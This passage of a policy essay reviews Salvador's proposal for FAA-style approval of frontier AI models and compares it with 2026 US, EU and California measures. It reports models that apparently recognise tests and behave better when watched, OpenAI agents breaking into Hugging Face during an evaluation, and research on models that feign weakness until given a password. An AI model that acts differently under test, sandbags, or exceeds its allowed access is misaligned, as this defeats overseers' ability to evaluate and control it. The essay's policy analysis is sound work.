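Salvador accepts that the data are missing but doubts that approval requires precise probabilities. A regulator could instead require companies to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as long as the risk is already below a clearly unacceptable level. He also suggests that many trials in a sandbox, a protected testing environment, could substitute for some of the experience the FAA and FDA have accumulated.

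The point about trials is partly convincing. A computer can run 30,000 tests much faster than a clinic can enrol 30,000 patients, so sample size need not be the main obstacle. But the trials can only include situations testers have thought of, and no trial can safely reproduce the worst outcomes, such as an epidemic started with a model's help. The standard of reasonable practicability doesn't avoid the problem, because officials still need a rough estimate of a risk to decide whether it is below the unacceptable level.

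Salvador calls specifying the basis perhaps the most threatening challenge of all. A long list of conditions is manageable, since the FAA's code for large airliners contains thousands. Benchmarks become useless within a few years as models reach the top scores, but a well-staffed agency could replace them. He worries more about whether officials can foresee every threat. Aviation regulators recognised that both pilots might become incapacitated, so they require an emergency way for a flight attendant to enter the cockpit. AI regulators have only a few years of experience to learn from, compared with decades in aviation.

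Officials may also assume that future harms will be no worse than past ones, an error Salvador calls the Lucretius problem. And threats can interact, so a model might meet each requirement separately and still be dangerous.

Even a complete list of requirements would be useless without tests that work. Clinical trials can take a decade, and aircraft manufacturers fly thousands of hours of tests, using methods that regulators know well. Research on testing AI is newer and less coordinated, so the available tests may not match the requirements. The FAIA might then have to drop from the basis any requirements that nobody can test.

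### Recognised tests and harmful tests

Findings from 2026 make the case for approval harder to make in some respects. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that newer Anthropic models attacked less than an earlier one but more often said they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the models may behave better when they suspect a test. If they do, the 30,000 clean trials in the robots.txt example might not show how the model behaves outside trials.

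A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. This strengthens the contrast with drugs, because a patient's liver does not respond differently to a drug just because it is given in a trial. It also weakens Salvador's hope for the sandbox, since adding more recognisable tests would not fix the flaw. Such a test is unreliable by his own standard, because a model that would break the rule in ordinary use could pass it. Full access to the model might help the FAIA find signs of the problem in the model's internal activity, but Salvador wants that access mainly so that the agency can repeat experiments.

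Testing can also cause harm before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). A rule that applied only to release would not have prevented the break-in, so the incident supports Salvador's decision to regulate earlier.

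Salvador says that developers should run dangerous experiments in protected environments, but he gives few details. The FAIA must accept the certification plan before the formal tests begin, so it could set stricter containment rules and refuse plans that don't meet them. Since testing starts during training, the Training Authorization would need a similar condition. Containment may also conflict with realism. Giving the model access to the real internet can make a test harder to recognise, but it also gives a misbehaving model more opportunity to harm outsiders.

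### Review before release in the United States

In June 2026, a White House executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The order states that it doesn't create a licensing regime, but Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that it has created one in practice.

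Londoño's main example is Anthropic's Fable model. When Anthropic decided to widen access to Fable and another model, Mythos, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut both models down. The company said it had worked with officials on testing and that they had assured it the model was safe. Several weeks later, after private negotiations, it brought Fable back with tighter restrictions. Londoño objects that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

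Londoño also opposes FDA-style approval, but thinks a process established by Congress would at least offer public reasons and a chance to appeal. Salvador's scheme would meet part of this objection, because the Board would have to connect a refusal to a requirement in the Certification Basis. But if the early requirements were broad principles, companies might still struggle to predict the Board's decision. The FAIA could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its requirements while keeping some test questions secret, so developers could not train their models to pass the tests.

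The White House has been less open about its testing framework. It announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

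On September 29 President Trump and leaders of the largest AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether these steps will later become law, but it does not require companies to get anyone's permission before a release.

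A bill under negotiation in the Senate would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and disagreed about who should run the tests.

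Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. In October the committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own framework with a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

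Under approval regulation, a company would have to keep waiting if the FAIA did nothing. A power to block releases is weaker in this important respect, because the company could release the model unless the government acted in time. The government would also need enough evidence to justify stepping in, much of which the company would hold. The commerce secretary's proposed right to demand proof would reduce this disadvantage, especially if the secretary could use it before release.

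## Monitoring, enforcement and the cost of the scheme

### Duties after release

Because AI advances quickly, Salvador relies on the standing duties in the instructions for continued safety rather than asking companies to renew a model's certificate at regular intervals.

The company and the FAIA repeat the capability tests periodically, using the newest methods of drawing out a model's full ability. A model can become more capable without any change to its weights if programmers write better software around it. For example, a program that has the model attempt a task several times and submits the best attempt may solve problems that the model failed at release.

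The company must also tell the FAIA when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a safety or security problem. The model normally stays in use, and testers repeat a sample of the earlier tests if the change is significant. The FDA has a more precise tool for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can agree a plan with the agency that specifies which later changes it may make and which would trigger a new review (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). The FAIA could write similar limits into the model deployment card.

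When a model causes harm, or nearly does, the company reports the incident to a central database. Over time, these reports would supply some of the statistics on risk that AI regulators lack. Salvador sets no deadline for reporting, but newer rules do (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act, allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's SB 53, a law for developers that train models with at least 10^26 FLOP, allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

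The FAIA also inspects the company's sites, more often for riskier models. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate.

Experience at the FDA suggests that monitoring after approval may be the weakest phase. Rost judges the agency's monitoring of AI-enabled devices "structurally weaker" than its review before approval. The FDA depends heavily on manufacturers' own reports once devices are on the market. It had authorised more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by early 2025. Rost's rating is one analyst's view and does not cover drugs. But the FAIA would face a similar problem, because a company has less reason to volunteer evidence once it has its certificate. The FAIA would have far fewer products to monitor, though they would change more often.

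### Powers to withdraw a model

Salvador does not say how large the fines should be or which breaches would justify revoking a certificate. Governments have since adopted or proposed several comparable powers. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

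In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a shutdown bill in July 2026, days after news of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which other House members introduced the same day, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop a model's development as well as its deployment, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

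| Regime | Power over a model | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Salvador's scheme | Suspend or revoke certification after a breach | Not stated |
| EU AI Act, in force | Restrict access to the market | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, in force | None | $1 million per violation |
| Shutdown bill | Order a shutdown or limits in an emergency | $2 million a day for lacking a kill switch; $20 million a day for defying an order |
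| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation per day under the reporting rules |

Both American bills require an emergency before officials can act. Under Salvador's scheme the FAIA would only have to find that the company had broken a condition of its certificate, which is easier to establish and allows earlier action.

No regime can recall every model, however, because an order can stop a company from serving customers but can't retrieve stolen or published weights. For a model with published weights, the decision before release is the last chance to keep it from spreading. This is a better argument for approval in advance than Salvador's claim about recall powers.

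### The thirteen challenges

*Certified Safe* lists thirteen challenges to the scheme. Salvador grades the first twelve as deep, blurry or shallow, based on his own judgment. Deep challenges need much further work, blurry ones cannot yet be judged, and shallow ones are unlikely to be serious barriers. He leaves the thirteenth ungraded because it compares the scheme with other policies.

| Challenge | Type | Grade |
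|---|---|---|
| Deployment without approval, including secret internal use | Enforcement | Deep |
| Writing a complete list of requirements | Demonstration | Deep |
| Showing that a model meets each requirement | Demonstration | Deep |
| Decay of the compute threshold | Resources | Deep |
| Delay, and its effect on the US lead in AI | Competition | Deep |
| Falsified experiments and results | Enforcement | Blurry |
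| Neglect of required safety and security measures | Enforcement | Blurry |
| Measuring the size and likelihood of risks | Demonstration | Blurry |
| Recruiting skilled staff | Resources | Blurry |
| Training without approval | Enforcement | Shallow |
| Regulating an industry with many companies | Resources | Shallow |
| Burdens on small and new companies | Competition | Shallow |
| Other kinds of regulation might work better | Fundamental | None |

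### Hidden training and false results

Training a model above the threshold in secret would be difficult, because few data centres can handle such a run and the cost is hard to conceal. Salvador wants the FAIA to audit large data centres, some of them at random. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. This would make it harder to hide a large run by dividing it among providers. Chip designers might also add hardware that lets a regulator check what a chip is doing.

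The shallow grade rested partly on a duty to report large computing clusters, which has since lapsed with Biden's executive order. Congress would have to recreate that duty. The grade also depends on the threshold staying high, since a lower one would force the FAIA to look for much smaller runs in many more places.

Salvador is less sure that the FAIA could detect falsified results, and cites Volkswagen as a warning. The company fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with "defeat devices", which reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. It gave regulators false and incomplete explanations until August 2015, when an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told the regulators about the devices.

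The Boeing 737 MAX is a more awkward case for Salvador because Boeing misled the FAA, the agency whose process he copies. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the aircraft from a requirement, and during certification it concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a federal fraud charge.

An experiment on a model is harder for regulators to observe and interpret than a test flight. Salvador relies on the FAIA's secret repeats of experiments, its private tests, and its staff taking part in many of the company's experiments. He also thinks that a few false results would not necessarily undermine a certification decision. The Volkswagen case suggests that the private tests matter most, because its cars would have passed the laboratory test however often officials repeated it, and only a different kind of test, on the road, could show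 that they performed differently outside the laboratory.

A company might also drop safeguards that its authorization or deployment card requires. It could skip costly tests during training, or remove safety training that makes a released model less useful. Inspections might reveal this, and users might notice a change in a public model's behaviour. But a model's answers vary from one occasion to the next, so small changes are hard to detect. Verification also gets harder as companies add layers of protection.

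Salvador adds that a certificate known to require strong security may deter thieves even if the company has secretly relaxed its security. This is a weak reassurance, since a capable intelligence service could test the defences itself. He rates the challenge "blurry".

### Secret use inside the company

Unapproved deployment is the only enforcement challenge that Salvador grades as deep. A company could get one model certified and then release a different or modified one. Researchers have shown that a model can imitate a weaker one until someone enters a password, so the FAIA needs proof that the model it tests is the one it monitored during training. Salvador suggests hardware-based verification and model identification numbers, like those the FDA requires for medical devices, but he doubts that the numbers would stop a company determined to cheat.

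A company could also use an uncertified model only internally, where no customer would notice. Salvador finds it somewhat reassuring that the company must first train the model, which the FAIA can detect. Detecting training helps against a model trained in secret, but in his own example, a company finishes an authorised run and then quietly gives its engineers a copy. The FAIA would know that this model exists but not how the company was using it. Running a copy also takes far less computation than training, so it is much easier to hide among a company's ordinary work.

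Salvador's main remedy is to protect and reward whistleblowers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a "right to warn" the public about risks. Salvador wants federal law to stop companies from enforcing agreements that forbid criticism or taking away an employee's shares in retaliation. Rewards can be large. In 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded whistleblowers more than $500 million.

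Salvador also argues that companies would rarely risk cheating, because they need the regulator's goodwill for their next model. Carpenter and Ezell make the same point about drug companies, which depend on continual new approvals. An AI model loses its lead within about a year, so a company that faced slower and stricter reviews after a violation could quickly fall behind. Aircraft makers need new approvals less often, and Salvador suggests this may explain why Boeing took the risk.

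The argument is persuasive for ordinary violations but much weaker for secret internal use, which Salvador expects to be most tempting when a company believes immensely valuable AI is close. Such a company may care more about the model it already has than about its next application for approval. The threat must also be credible, and a government that fears losing its lead to China may hesitate to hold back one of its few leading developers.

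Some rules now cover internal use, but none requires developers to get permission for it. Kodama and Chen explain that under SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must normally send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months. The law also protects employees in California who work on risk and report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which may leave much internal use outside the Commission's powers.

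The FRONTIER Act would require similar quarterly summaries at the federal level and have outside assessors examine internal use at the largest companies. It would also override state laws that impose new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, so it could displace much of SB 53.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Salvador's scheme would replace this voluntary wait with a mandatory one, which would end only when the FAIA approved internal use. Because engineers must run a model to test it, the law would have to define where testing ends and deployment begins, which Salvador does not do.

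### Delay and the lead over China

The FAIA would slow companies down by requiring more testing than they would choose to do. Salvador rates this delay as "deep" because he thinks American security depends on staying ahead of China in AI, and no company's lead lasts longer than a year. He cites nuclear energy as a warning, since critics blame approval rules for slowing innovation there, although he concedes that regulation may not be the whole explanation.

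Salvador expects the delay to shrink as officials and companies gain experience. The FDA's median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, while the number of approvals rose. This is encouraging, but the improvement averaged only about half a month per year, and the figures exclude the years of clinical trials before review. An eleven-month review would also take up much of the time between one generation of AI models and the next.

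Salvador does not estimate the delay his scheme would cause. The effect of that delay would depend on how long each review took and whether a company could develop its next model in the meantime.

| Model | Release without certification | Release if work on the next model continues during review | Release if the next model must wait for the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 18 | Month 23 | Month 23 |
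| Second | Month 36 | Month 41 | Month 46 |
| Third | Month 54 | Month 59 | Month 69 |

A company that keeps working during review stays five months behind an unregulated rival. If work on each model must wait for the previous one's certificate, the company is 15 months behind by the third model, which is more than the lead Salvador wants to protect. This could happen if the company relied on each new model to help build its successor but could not use it internally until the FAIA approved it. Restricting internal use before approval addresses the deepest enforcement problem, but it might also cause the longest delay.

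Slow reviews could reduce the American lead in AI, but the scheme's security requirements offset some of this loss, because a stolen model could eliminate the lead at once. Salvador warns against speeding up reviews by making them less reliable.

### Staff and small companies

The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. The FAIA would need fewer people, but it would have to compete for them with some of the richest companies in the world. About 15 percent of Americans work in government, compared with about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates. A 2020 survey found that these specialists rate government jobs below academia and industry for growth opportunities, colleagues and freedom to pursue research.

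Salvador grades the problem as blurry because the FAIA would handle few projects at a time and could hire academics as consultants. He also suggests that trusted developers could supply automated tests, so that only senior officials would need rare expertise. This would save staff, but it would make the FAIA more dependent on the companies it must check for false results.

Money is a related constraint. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo that favours compulsory vetting, puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at $15 million and proposes at least $100 million a year. Salvador's present employer, the America First Policy Institute, also supports that figure. Salvador suggests charging applicants fees, as the FDA does. Fees provide slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products. He warns that they could also give the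 industry influence over its regulator.

Approval can favour large companies, which can afford the process and tend to get faster decisions as they gain experience with it. Salvador considers this a shallow problem because small companies rarely train models above the threshold, and the government could subsidise those that do.

The FRONTIER Act bases some of its duties on developers' finances as well as computation. The duty to publish a safety framework, for example, applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, presents this as a way to spare smaller innovators from red tape. These thresholds would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

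### Liability and rules for applications

Salvador also considers alternatives to the scheme, such as liability law, which makes companies pay for harm they cause through negligence. He objects that negligence is hard to prove when nobody understands the models well, and that damages for a catastrophe could exceed everything the company owns. A company that follows common industry practice is also unlikely to be found negligent, so it has little reason to invent better safeguards.

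All three objections come from Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who nevertheless thinks that liability should be at the centre of AI governance. The best reply is that Congress could make developers liable without proof of negligence and require them to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the risks before release. Officials would not have to foresee every danger, which is the hardest part of writing a Certification Basis. But insurers would have little data for setting premiums, and no payment can undo a catastrophe. Liability is therefore more useful as an addition to approval than as a substitute, and Salvador accepts it as an addition.

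Another option is to regulate only applications, such as medical or financial products built on a model. Salvador objects that someone could steal a model before any application is built, that such rules would not cover internal use, and that regulators would not have enough access to the underlying model.

The case for regulating AI by application is that a specialist regulator knows what to test. The FDA can check whether a program finds tumours in scans, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. This is a good reason to leave harms such as biased medical advice to existing agencies. Application rules do not address requests to a general-purpose model for help with a weapon, because no specialist regulator oversees that use.

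### Private regulators and the FRONTIER Act

Under a proposal called regulatory markets, governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators, which would compete to develop better methods. Salvador doubts that a handful of developers could support a competitive market. He also thinks private regulators would have little reason to share what they learned and might close at any time. He considers the models too valuable to entrust to small firms.

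A House discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, from June 2026, included a version of this idea in which the government licenses private assessors called independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which went to two House committees on July 23, keeps them (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The bill would require any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed organisation. The organisation would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than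 $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, argues that competing assessors could keep improving their methods while the government held them to one public standard. The government would have to revoke an assessor's licence if the models the assessor had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

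These provisions partly address Salvador's concerns. The reports would give the government some of the knowledge he feared would stay in private hands, and companies could impose security rules on the assessors. But the market would still be very small, and an assessor might depend on a single client for most of its income. Sexton warns that organisations paid by the companies they assess could become rubber stamps. The threat of losing a licence reduces this danger, but the government may not learn that an assessment was too lenient until something has gone wrong.

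Sexton also points out that the bill does not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, but a company can release a model without waiting for an assessment. Congress could change this and still keep private assessors by making release depend on their approval. Salvador sees no particular reason why private regulators could not hold that power.
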